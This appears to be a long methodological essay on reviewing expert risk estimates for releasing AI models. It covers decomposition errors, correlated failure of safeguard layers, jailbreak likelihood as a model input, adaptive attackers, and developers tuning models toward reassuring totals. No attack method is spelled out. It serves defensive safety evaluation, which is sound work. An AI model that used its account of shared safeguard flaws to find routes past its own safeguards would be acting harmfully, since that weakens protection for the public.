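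This is much more reassuring about the arithmetic than about the numbers. The reviewers had read a draft with Righetti's own estimates and reasoning, so they may have anchored on them. Righetti accepted that risk to give them more information. The final estimates also came from people who had just seen the model's answer. A stricter check would compare the model's totals with the quick estimates from the first step.

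The reviewers became less certain with each link in the chain. For the number of capable people, the median 5th and 95th percentiles were about one order of magnitude apart. For the yearly chance of an epidemic they were two orders apart, and for expected deaths three. The subject experts' ranges show the same pattern:

| Subject experts' median answers, without new AI capabilities | Central estimate | 5th to 95th percentile |
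|---|---|---|
| Capable people | 75,000 | 20,000 to 238,000 |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic | 0.2% | 0.01% to 1% |
| Expected deaths per year | 5,000 | 58 to 237,000 |

If a company published only the last row, readers couldn't see how much the experts know about the first. Reviewers should report these intermediate results, because a decision may depend on one of them. For example, a company could use the estimated number of capable people to decide how widely it needs to restrict access.

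The group medians are also inconsistent with each other. In the AI scenario, the subject experts' median chance of an epidemic triples, from 0.2 to 0.6 per cent, but their median for expected deaths rises only from 5,000 to 7,000. Righetti's model keeps severity the same in this scenario, so expected deaths should triple too. They probably don't because each median can come from a different person. To measure the effect of AI, a reviewer should calculate the ratio of each expert's AI-scenario estimate to their baseline estimate, then take the median of those ratios.

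The reviewers' comments revealed problems that the totals did not. Five reviewers doubted that the chance of getting past the non-laboratory obstacles was a useful parameter to estimate. One reviewer wrote of losing track of their own view during the process. When almost half of a panel doubts a component, it should be redefined before anyone collects more numbers.

### Comparing the result with a limit

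Whoever sets the limit also has to specify which feature of the distribution must stay below it. In the running example, the guarded model adds 130 expected deaths a year. Suppose the simulation produces a lognormal distribution with a mean of 130 and a 90 per cent range from one-sixth of the median to six times the median. The median is then about 72 deaths, the range runs from 12 to 430, and there is a 17 per cent chance that the true expected toll is above 200.

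With an illustrative limit of 200 deaths, this release passes if the company requires only the mean to be below the limit, but fails if it requires 90 per cent confidence of being below the limit. Either rule is defensible, but the company should choose one before it sees the result.

California's SB 53, which Jackson and colleagues cite, sets a threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage but doesn't give a maximum acceptable yearly probability of reaching it. Someone has to supply that probability before a simulated risk can pass or fail.

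### Finding the disagreement that matters

When experts' totals fall on opposite sides of a limit, the reviewer can find out why by swapping their answers one at a time. In an invented case, Carla accepts the estimates in the running example, but Dan disagrees with four of them. One is the chance that an attempt meets collapsed safeguards, where a universal jailbreak gives the attacker the unguarded model's full help throughout. Carla thinks this won't happen, while Dan gives it a 10 per cent chance.

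| Estimate | Carla | Dan | Carla's total with Dan's answer | Dan's total with Carla's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 5 | 6 | 156 | 219 |
| Deaths per success | 10,000 | 12,000 | 156 | 219 |
| Circumvention time per request | 2 days | 2.5 days | 70 | 341 |
| Chance of collapsed safeguards | 0% | 10% | 236 | 101 |
| All answers unchanged | | | 130 | 263 |

Only the chance of collapse moves either expert's estimate across the limit of 200 deaths a year. A collapse would leave the model unguarded and add 1,195 deaths a year. With Carla's other answers, a 10 per cent chance of collapse gives a total of 0.9 × 130 + 0.1 × 1,195, or about 236. The total reaches the limit when the chance of collapse is 6.6 per cent, so Carla and Dan can stop arguing about deaths per success and concentrate on whether the chance is above or below that figure.

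Murray and colleagues suggest accounting for safeguards in their cyber risk models by multiplying by one more factor, the probability that an attacker gets unrestricted access to the AI's capabilities. A reviewer who does this should apply the factor only to the uplift, not to the total risk, because attackers without access keep their baseline chance of success. The reviewer should also add the uplift from partly successful circumvention, which accounts for all of Carla's 130 deaths.

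Changing one answer at a time can miss the combined effect of several changes. In Righetti's model, raising science graduates' laboratory success to 10 per cent leaves expected deaths below 10,000 a year, and raising their attempt rate to one per million leaves them below 33,000. Raising both gives more than 100,000. If no single change alters the verdict, the reviewer should try pairs, starting with factors that could plausibly rise together.

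Murray and colleagues rank factors by a different measure, Shapley values, which divide an increase among its causes. In a model that multiplies its factors, each factor's share is the logarithm of its own increase divided by the logarithm of the total increase. In the data-theft example, the unguarded model multiplied attackers by 1.5, attempts by 1.5, the chance of success by 2 and damage by 1.25. The chance of success therefore accounts for about 40 per cent of the increase, attackers and attempts for 23 per cent each, and damage for 13 per cent.

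They also measure how much the distribution of total risk would change if someone learned the true value of one factor. All four factors contributed about equally to the uncertainty, so better data on any one of them would not have made the totals precise. But a release decision may not require a precise total. In the table above, circumvention time moves Dan's total by 78 deaths without changing the verdict, so ranking factors by their effect on the total would overstate its importance to the decision.

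Before commissioning research on a disagreement, the reviewer should check whether it comes from how respondents interpreted the question. One survey that Righetti consulted asked whether a virus already known to science could cause an epidemic. The answers formed two clusters among both experts and superforecasters, so few would have been near the median. Some people who answered above 95 per cent cited past pandemic strains, which would not necessarily cause a new pandemic today. Many were also unsure whether to allow for public health measures. Better wording might have removed part of the split, and Righetti gave the survey little weight.

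Such checks matter most where there are few past cases to settle an argument. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) concludes that biosecurity panels therefore have a particular need for calibration training and structured ways to bring out disagreement.

### Choosing the next test

Once the reviewer knows which estimate determines the outcome of the case, they can look for evidence that would narrow it. Before collecting a piece of evidence, they can calculate its value of information, which measures how much the evidence would be worth.

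Suppose a reviewer accepts Carla's other answers but thinks she and Dan are equally likely to be right about collapse. The average chance of collapse is then 5 per cent and the uplift is 183 deaths, just under the limit. An outside team could spend a month looking for a universal jailbreak while the company practises detecting and closing it. The reviewer gives the safeguards a 90 per cent chance of passing this test if Carla is right and a 30 per cent chance if Dan is.

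| Result | Chance of this result | Chance that Dan is right | Uplift, deaths per year | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 60% | 25% | 157 | Release |
| Fail | 40% | 87.5% | 223 | Hold back |

The jailbreak test has a 40 per cent chance of reversing the decision, so it is probably worth a month's delay. A study showing that circumvention takes 2.5 days per request would lower the uplift from 183 to 126, a larger change than either result of the jailbreak test would produce. But it would not change the company's decision to release the model.

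The Forecasting Research Institute has developed a way to find informative questions when nobody knows what to test. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They asked which earlier events would change each person's estimate, and turned the answers into 75 yes-or-no questions with clear criteria. These events form a conditional tree, a diagram that shows how much each event would raise or lower the probability of the final outcome.

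Eight forecasters, nearly all of them officially designated superforecasters, then estimated how likely each event was and how they would update if it did or didn't happen. The researchers scored each question by the size of the expected update, so a question scores low if its event almost certainly won't happen, even if that event would change someone's mind completely.

Among questions that will resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms (*p* = 0.025). But the best of all the interview questions would be expected to reduce the forecasters' uncertainty about extinction by only about 6 per cent, compared with 0.3 per cent for the best platform question. A safeguard review should be able to do better, because it covers about a year and its organisers can run experiments instead of waiting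 for events.

McCaslin and colleagues caution that their sample was small and the process laborious. They recommend writing only one or two questions per interview in future. They calculated each person's score before averaging, and note that averaging the group's updates first can give quite different results.

A safety team could adapt the method by asking each expert which test result would move their estimate across the limit. The answers may differ between camps, so a single test may persuade only one side of a panel. The institute brought together people concerned about extinction from AI and people sceptical of it. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the most informative questions for each group were fairly distinct. The concerned group's top questions tended to be about whether researchers can align AI with human intentions, while the sceptics wanted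 to see real demonstrations of dangerous capabilities.

The score also depends on people correctly predicting their own updates, which the institute has not yet checked because its earliest questions resolve in 2030. A safety team can check this much sooner by having each expert write down, before a red-team test, the estimates they would give after a pass and after a fail. The reviewer can then compare these with the estimates the experts give after the test.

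## Finding errors that decomposition adds or hides

Swapping experts' answers can reveal errors only in estimates they disagree about. Carla and Dan used the same model, so if it leaves out a route to harm or treats two related steps as independent, both totals are wrong and the comparison won't show it. These errors come from how the reviewer split the question. Some make a release look safer than it is and others make it look more dangerous, so the reviewer needs a separate test for each kind.

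### Missing paths

A risk model counts only the routes that somebody put into it. In *Facts vs. Fears*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) describe a 1978 experiment on whether people notice missing routes. They showed college students a fault tree of reasons why a car won't start, which ended with a branch for "all other problems". The students estimated how many of every 100 failures each branch caused. Some saw six named branches, and others saw only three of them. Students who noticed the gap should have added the missing branches' share to "all other problems".

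| Group | Branches removed | Share given to "other" | Share due, judging by the full tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93 students | None | 7.8% | |
| 29 students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| 13 mechanics | None | 6.0% | |
| 16 mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 21.5% | 44.1% |

Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics, who had about 15 years' experience on average, almost as insensitive to missing branches as the students. That seems a little harsh, since the mechanics gave "other" about half of the share it should have received, compared with 30 per cent for students with the same tree. But the mechanics' experience did not solve the problem. In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also thought starting failures less likely overall, so a missing branch can lower the total as well as distort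 the shares.

Suppose a panel makes the same error as the students and gives "other" 14 per cent of the risk when it should have given 47. If its estimates for the listed routes are right, the true total is about 1.6 times the panel's estimate. A careful team would probably not leave out half of the main branches, as the trees in the experiment did. But everyone in the experiment had experience of cars, while few reviewers have experience of biological attacks.

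Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for the low "other" estimates. People may fail to think of the missing causes, be unsure which branch a cause belongs to, or trust that whoever drew the tree listed everything important. The third would be especially worrying when the developer draws the tree and outside experts only fill in the numbers.

Murray and colleagues set the leak term for unlisted routes to zero, both for alternative routes and for steps that an attacker must complete. For a necessary step, the leak term is the chance that the attacker reaches the goal without completing it, for example by buying stolen data from an employee instead of breaking in. Omitting it matters little when the listed steps are likely to succeed. If attackers have a 1 in 1,000 chance of bypassing the whole chain, including that chance raises a 12 per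 cent estimate to 12.1 per cent. But it raises a 1 in 10,000 estimate to about 11 in 10,000, so a reviewer should not set the leak term to zero in a model of a rare catastrophe.

A decomposition can also omit whole scenarios. Righetti suggests treating the estimate for lone attackers and very small groups as a lower bound on the total biological risk from such AI systems. A company that compares this figure with a limit for all biological misuse would leave out the risk from larger groups and states.

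To estimate how many routes are missing, the reviewer can ask two teams to list routes separately, before either sees the developer's tree. If one team lists 12 routes, the other lists 10, and 8 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 12 × 10 ÷ 8 = 15, of which the teams have found 14. If only 4 appear on both lists, the estimate is 30 and they have found 18. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. The method assumes that every route is equally easy to think of. Since both teams will think of the obvious ones, it probably underestimates how many they missed.

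### Unpacking

Listing the possibilities an event covers can raise people's estimates of its probability even when the list adds nothing new, an effect psychologists call unpacking. In *Support Theory* (1994), Tversky and Koehler argue that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, and that a detailed description seems more likely than a vague one. For example, "death due to an accident" covers the same deaths as a list of traffic accidents, drowning, electrocution and any other accident, but people usually give the list a higher probability.

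Experts' probabilities for separate outcomes can also add up to more than 100 per cent. In *Probability Judgment in Medicine* (Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues, 1995), 52 physicians in Tel Aviv read about a man who had just had a heart attack. Each judged the chance of one of four outcomes. The averages were 14 per cent for dying in hospital, 26 for dying later within a year, 55 for living one to ten years and 69 for living longer. Exactly one of these must happen, so the averages should add up to 100, but they came to 164.

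All four averages were also above the frequencies in the medical literature, so the detail made people less accurate here, though it doesn't always. In another test, 59 hospital doctors at Stanford gave probabilities for the causes of a patient's stomach pain. When the form named two diagnoses, doctors gave "none of the above" 50 per cent. When it named three more, doctors gave those three and "none of the above" a combined 69 per cent. Nobody knew the right answer, and the longer list may have reminded doctors of illnesses they had overlooked.

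In a safeguard review, unpacking mostly affects steps with several alternative routes. In the data-theft example, criminals had a 30 per cent chance of getting in by deceiving an employee. Suppose the reviewer splits this into deception by email, by phone and in person, and experts estimate the chances at 20, 15 and 10 per cent. If the three are independent, the combined chance is 1 − 0.8 × 0.85 × 0.9, or 39 per cent. Splitting the step has raised the estimate by nearly a third without any new evidence about criminals.

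Splitting a step into only success and failure does not seem to inflate the total probability. When Redelmeier and colleagues asked one group of medical students for the chance that the heart patient would survive the hospital stay and another for the chance that he would die, the answers added up to 99 per cent. The reviewer can therefore concentrate on steps with three or more alternatives, asking half the panel about the step as a whole and the other half about each route. If the combined estimate for the routes is much higher than the estimate for the whole step, the reviewer should ask whether the list reminded people of real possibilities or only made familiar ones more vivid.

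Two precautions reduce the effect. *Support Theory* reports that it is weaker when people judge frequencies, which is a reason to ask "out of 1,000 attempts, how many succeed?" Redelmeier and colleagues recommend comparing possibilities at similar levels of detail. A tree that splits hacking into five routes but leaves bribery as a single line will probably overstate hacking's share of the risk.

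The wording of the final report matters for the same reason. Redelmeier and colleagues described a patient with fever and headache to 148 medical students. When the description ended with five possible diagnoses, 32 per cent recommended a brain scan, compared with 20 per cent when it mentioned only sinusitis. A board might likewise demand more safeguards after reading about five ways to misuse a model than after reading about one, even if the reported total risk is the same.

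### Long chains

Splitting an attack into necessary steps tends to lower the estimated chance that it succeeds. Six steps that each succeed 80 per cent of the time give a 26 per cent chance overall, while six at 95 per cent give 74 per cent. Few experts could say whether 80 or 95 per cent is right for a step they have never seen anyone attempt, but the overall estimate is nearly three times as high with the second figure.

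Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, calls the misuse of such chains the "multiple-stage fallacy". His main example is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave him at best a 50 per cent chance at each, and arrived at about a 2 per cent chance overall. By the following March, Trump had passed four stages. Silver's figures implied a 25 per cent chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets put the chance at 74 per cent.

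One surprising outcome can't show that a 2 per cent forecast was wrong. The wiki page *Multiple stage fallacy* makes the narrower criticism that Silver's 50 per cent for the late stages was too low, given that Trump would already have passed the early ones.

Yudkowsky attributes the error to three mistakes: people fail to assume that the earlier steps succeeded, overlook other routes to the outcome, and avoid probabilities near 0 or 100 per cent. Conditional questions and OR steps reduce the first two. Even then, Yudkowsky points out, people struggle to imagine being surprised several times in a row and to revise their views as far as the real events would require.

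Yudkowsky's worst example was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that someone cryonically frozen after death will later be revived. Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, replied that the estimates already assumed success at the earlier steps and that no alternative route was likely enough to matter. Kaufman also defended the method in general, saying that businesses use it to predict how many people who see an offer will buy, and that it does much better there than guessing the final figure. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post quoted a participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, as saying that its top forecasters used the method all the time.

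Kaufman is right that multiplying steps is a sound method, but the sales example supports it only where people have data. A business can count how many customers drop out at each step and correct its estimates within weeks. A reviewer can do something similar for phishing, but not for most steps of a biological attack. Kaufman also concedes that the first version of the cryonics model had so many separate "other" categories that together they added up to a 75 per cent chance of failure. This is another example of unpacking, applied here to the ways a plan can fail.

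Experts' reluctance to give extreme probabilities can bias a chain's overall estimate in either direction. Ten steps that each succeed 98 per cent of the time give 82 per cent overall, but experts who won't go above 90 per cent would get 35 per cent. Three steps that each succeed 2 per cent of the time give 8 in a million, but experts who won't go below 10 per cent would get 1 in 1,000, which is 125 times too high. A long chain therefore understates the risk when most steps are easy for the attacker, but a reviewer can't assume that it always does.

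A good test is to merge the steps into larger blocks and ask experts who haven't seen the finer version to estimate an attacker's chance of getting through each block. If six steps are each rated at 80 per cent, the attacker has about a 50 per cent chance of getting through any three and a 26 per cent chance of getting through all six. If the new experts put each block of three at 75 per cent, the total is 56 per cent, and the reviewer should find out which step the first panel rated too low.

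### Layers that fail together

Multiplying the separate probabilities of two failures also gives the wrong answer when the failures share a cause. Fallacy Files' *The Independence Fallacy* discusses the Clark family, who lost two babies. A paediatrician put the chance of one cot death at about 1 in 8,500 and squared it to get 1 in 73 million for two. But cot deaths tend to run in families, perhaps because of shared genes or surroundings. If the chance of a second death after a first were 1 in 100, the figure would have been 1 in 850,000.

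Safeguards can have the same problem. Suppose each of two layers misses 10 per cent of attacks. If they fail independently, 1 per cent of attacks get past both. Now suppose half of each layer's misses come from a shared flaw, such as a kind of disguise that neither can detect. That flaw lets 5 per cent of all attacks through both layers. Each layer independently misses about one in 19 of the remaining attacks, so both miss a further 0.3 per cent or so of all attacks. In total, about 5.3 per cent of attacks get past both layers.

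| Number of layers | Attacks that get through if layers fail independently | Attacks that get through with the shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.0% |

A third layer with the same flaw adds almost no protection, but a developer who multiplied the three layers' test results would report a hundredfold improvement over a single layer.

Nuclear engineers call this common-cause failure. In 1975, one fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama damaged all five emergency core cooling systems because their control cables ran too close together. Analysts often represent such events with a beta factor, the share of one component's failures that would also disable its partners. In the table it is one half. However many layers there are, the rate at which they all fail together is at least the beta factor times the failure rate of one layer. Even a small beta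 factor matters when failures are rare. In the control-rod calculation from the *Reactor Safety Study*, raising it from zero to one in a hundred made a triple failure a million times more likely.

Engineers lower the beta factor by separating equipment and by using different designs for the same job. An AI company could train its classifiers on different data, build them on different models, and have separate teams write the rules without sharing a list of forbidden topics. It still shouldn't use a beta factor estimated for reactors, because attackers, unlike fires, search for a flaw that every layer shares.

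The company can measure this dependence with little extra work if it records what every layer would have done with each red-team attempt. It can then calculate what share of the attempts that beat the first layer would also beat the second. In this example, the share would be 10 per cent if the layers were independent and about 53 per cent with the shared flaw. Suppose 20 attempts beat the first layer. If the layers were independent, about two of those would also beat the second, and the chance of six or more doing so would be only about 1 per cent. If six do, the company should stop multiplying the layers' failure rates as if they were independent.

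When steps in an attack share a common cause, Murray and colleagues suggest adding that cause to the model. For example, if an attacker's skill affects several steps, skill can be added as an earlier event on which they all depend. When nobody can name the cause, a statistical tool called a copula can link the steps without changing the probability of each one. Murray and colleagues left copulas out of their cyber models for simplicity.

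Ignoring dependence between alternative routes has the opposite effect and overstates the attacker's chances. Suppose two routes both need the same jailbreak, which an attacker has a 10 per cent chance of finding, and each route then works half the time. Treating the routes as independent, with a 5 per cent chance each, gives a 9.75 per cent chance that at least one succeeds. The correct figure is 7.5 per cent, which is the 10 per cent chance of finding the jailbreak times the 75 per cent chance that at least one route then works. Murray and colleagues avoid this error by calculating the shared step once.

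### When the model itself is wrong

A model's output is the risk on the assumption that the model is right. In Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, *X* is the catastrophe and *A* means that the argument is sound, so the probability a decision-maker needs is

*P*(*X*) = *P*(*X* | *A*) *P*(*A*) + *P*(*X* | not *A*) *P*(not *A*).

Suppose a developer estimates the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 10,000. A reviewer thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the developer's argument contains a serious flaw, in which case the risk would be 1 in 100. The total risk is then 0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.01, or about 2 in 10,000, double the developer's figure. If the developer had reported 1 in a million, the total would be about 1 in 10,000, a hundred times the reported risk. The possible flaw contributes 1 in 10,000 by itself, so the total cannot fall below that however small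 the developer's figure is.

Allowing for an unknown error tends to raise an estimate that is close to zero, because almost any alternative is higher. For ordinary risks, Ord and colleagues accept the objection that the error could just as well have made the estimate too high. The correction hardly matters for larger risks. In the running example, the guarded model adds 130 deaths a year, and a 1 per cent chance that it is as dangerous as the unguarded one raises this only to about 141.

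A 1 per cent chance of a serious flaw may be too favourable an estimate for the developer. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1 and 1 per cent of papers would be retracted if all journals were scrutinised as closely as the top ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. In a sample from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11 per cent of statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding or copying. Audits of working spreadsheets found errors in around 88 per cent of them. Most such errors are harmless, but some in published models of AI misuse are not. The misprint in Clymer and colleagues' equations would make a dangerous release appear to save lives, and Righetti's figures for expected deaths appear to be medians rather than means.

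To estimate the chance of a flaw, Ord and colleagues consider three parts of an argument:

- The theory is the general account behind the model, for example that safeguards protect people by costing attackers time.
- The model applies the theory to the case, as the uplift model does with its seven inputs.
- The calculation turns the model into a number.

Suppose a reviewer is 99 per cent sure of the theory, 90 per cent sure that the model is adequate if the theory is, and 98 per cent sure of the arithmetic. The argument then has an 87 per cent chance of being sound. If the risk is 1 in 100 when the argument is unsound, the overall risk is about 14 in 10,000, compared with the developer's estimate of 1 in 10,000.

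The risk if the argument fails is the hardest number to supply, and Ord and colleagues offer only illustrative values for it. A safeguard review could reasonably use the holistic estimate that experts gave before they saw any components, because that estimate doesn't depend on the decomposition.

A second argument helps if it would fail for different reasons from the first. Two arguments that each have a 10 per cent chance of a flaw have a 1 per cent chance of both being flawed, but only if the flaws are independent. Two teams that rely on the same threat experts could both fail for the same reason, as could two classifiers trained on the same data.

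### Spurious confidence

Developers sometimes try to calculate their confidence in a whole safety argument from their confidence in each claim. An argument with 20 independent claims, each 99 per cent certain, has an 82 per cent chance of being entirely right. To reach 95 per cent overall, each claim would have to be 99.7 per cent certain. Murray and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and that independence is a doubtful assumption, but believe that ranges estimated by experts, combined with simulation, can still support confident conclusions.

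People can't reliably supply figures like 99.7 per cent. In experiments that Slovic and colleagues describe, participants said which of two causes of death was more common and gave the odds that they were right. They were right 73 per cent of the time when they gave odds of 100 to 1, and 90 per cent when they gave odds of a million to one or more. Ranges people gave that should have missed the true value 2 per cent of the time missed it 20 to 50 per cent of the time.

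Specialists can be just as overconfident. Seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could rise before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range that should have had a 50 per cent chance of containing the actual height, but none of the ranges contained it. Because they all assessed the same embankment, their errors may reflect one misleading feature of the site more than seven separate misjudgments. A panel that reviews a single AI model could be misled in the same way.

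In 2017, two NASA researchers, Graydon and Holloway, reviewed proposed techniques for quantifying confidence in safety arguments. They found that proponents usually supported a technique with an example that gave a plausible result, not with a controlled test. Graydon and Holloway then constructed cases in which the techniques gave implausible results. They concluded that the techniques need more validation before anyone relies on them to approve a critical system.

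Their criticism concerns confidence in an argument, not the probability of harm. Records can eventually show whether a forecast that 8 per cent of thefts will succeed was right, but there is no such record for checking a statement that a safety argument is 95 per cent certain. A company should therefore not treat the 95 per cent as a measurement, and should say what it would do if the argument failed.

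Forecasts of harm are hard to check when the harm is rare. Murray and colleagues propose comparing predictions with later damage and reviewing a model if, for example, it predicts a tenfold rise in losses but losses stay flat. This would work for common cybercrime. But in Righetti's model, the probability of ten years without an epidemic is 98.5 per cent at today's risk and 90 per cent in the AI scenario, so a decade without one would be only very weak evidence that the risk had stayed at today's level.

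### Attackers who adapt

The US Department of Homeland Security's 2006 bioterrorism risk assessment used event trees, as reactor engineers do. Experts gave probabilities for terrorists' choices, such as which disease to use, much as they would for a valve failure. In 2008 a National Research Council committee objected that terrorists choose their actions in response to defences. It advised the department not to base decisions on the assessment until it had corrected this and other faults.

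Ezell and colleagues challenged that conclusion in 2010. They defended event trees as one useful tool among several, and thought intelligence analysts could account for terrorists' knowledge when judging the probability of an attack.

Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, reject this use of the method as unjustified in general, mainly because terrorists can research several options before they decide. Ezell complained that they had "repackaged" limitations he had already identified. They replied in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011) that he had refuted none of their technical points, and added that estimates of what terrorists will do may be "worse than useless" when attackers know things that analysts don't.

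In a hypothetical system with ten possible entry points, exactly one is open. Analysts don't know which, so they give each a 10 per cent chance of being open and a 10 per cent chance of being the attacker's choice. Both sets of estimates are reasonable. Multiplying the two probabilities for each entry point and adding the results gives a 10 per cent chance of a break-in. But an attacker who can test all ten before choosing will always get in. Better estimates of each component wouldn't help, because the error comes from treating the attacker's choice as independent of which entry point is open.

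The same mistake exaggerates the value of safeguards. In the data-theft example, 70 per cent of criminals took the data out over the network and the rest used an insider, for an average success rate of 54 per cent. Suppose a new safeguard cuts success over the network from 60 per cent to 10. If the reviewer leaves the criminals' choices fixed, the average falls to 19 per cent, a benefit of 35 percentage points. If the criminals all switch to insiders, it falls only to 40 per cent, a benefit of 14 points.

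Brown and Cox's objection is strongest for choices between targets, routes and tools, and weaker for laboratory steps, where cells grow or die regardless of what anyone intends. A reviewer can keep the event tree for laboratory steps and model the choices twice, once with the share of attackers that experts expect to take each option and once with every attacker taking the best remaining option. If the safeguards meet the limit in both cases, the dispute over how well attackers choose doesn't affect the verdict. If they meet it only in the first, the case for release depends on attackers being badly informed, and the company should say so.

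Defenders adapt too. Slovic and colleagues note that dams and levees make floods rarer but encourage people to build on the flood plain, so average yearly losses can rise. Confidence in a classifier could similarly lead a company to release a more capable model or relax its identity checks. The reviewer should make sure that the safeguards in the risk model are the ones the company will still have after reading the result.

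### Components chosen to suit the answer

Yudkowsky warns that a motivated sceptic will be tempted to list more stages. A developer that wants to release a model has the same temptation. As the data-theft example shows, it can change the answer by adding stages, without altering any expert estimate.

| Change to the model | Chance that an attempt succeeds |
|---|---|
| None | 12% |
| Add two steps, choosing a target (90%) and selling the data (80%) | 8.6% |
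| Leave out software flaws as a way in | 8.1% |
| Both | 5.8% |

Together the changes halve the estimated risk, though each has a plausible reason. Criminals do choose targets and sell data, but those who can't choose a target never begin an attempt, and the theft harms people whether or not anyone buys the data. A team might leave out software flaws because a different report covers them.

This can happen without anyone cheating, because a team that gets an alarming total will look for mistakes, while one that gets a reassuring total may stop. Suppose a developer tries five defensible models whose errors are independent and typically a factor of three in either direction. The lowest of the five totals will usually be about 3.5 times too low. Righetti gives examples of experts who reached vastly different conclusions about nuclear terrorism and laboratory accidents even with similar models,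 so a developer can also choose among many defensible inputs.

Before building the cryonics model, Kaufman set the probability of success that would justify signing up, and then accepted a result below it. A developer can take a similar precaution against bias by giving an auditor its risk limit, its tree and its rule for combining estimates before any estimates arrive. It can still correct the model later, but it should publish each change with the total risk estimate before and after. If nearly all the corrections lower the estimated risk, the auditor should ask who looked for errors that made the estimate too low.

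A stronger test is to have a second team build its own tree from the same scenario, without knowing the limit or the first result. The second team uses the same experts' estimates wherever the two trees overlap, so a large gap between the totals comes mostly from the choice of components.

### A checklist for the reviewer

Before the experts answer:

1. Get the limit, the tree and the combination rule in writing, and keep a log of every later change.
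2. Have two teams list routes to harm separately, and include a chance above zero for routes that neither found.
3. Strike out any step that an attacker could skip or that another estimate already covers.

While the estimates come in:

4. Put some steps to part of the panel as a whole and to the rest in pieces. Investigate any gap larger than a factor of two.
5. Run every red-team attempt against all the safeguards, and use the measured joint failure rate in place of a product.

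Before the verdict:

6. Recalculate with every attacker taking the best option that the safeguards leave open.
7. Ask someone outside the team to rebuild the calculation from its written description, without the original spreadsheet.
8. Multiply the chance that the argument is flawed by the risk if it is, and don't accept a total below the result.
9. Report what each check did to the total, including any that the company decided not to act on.
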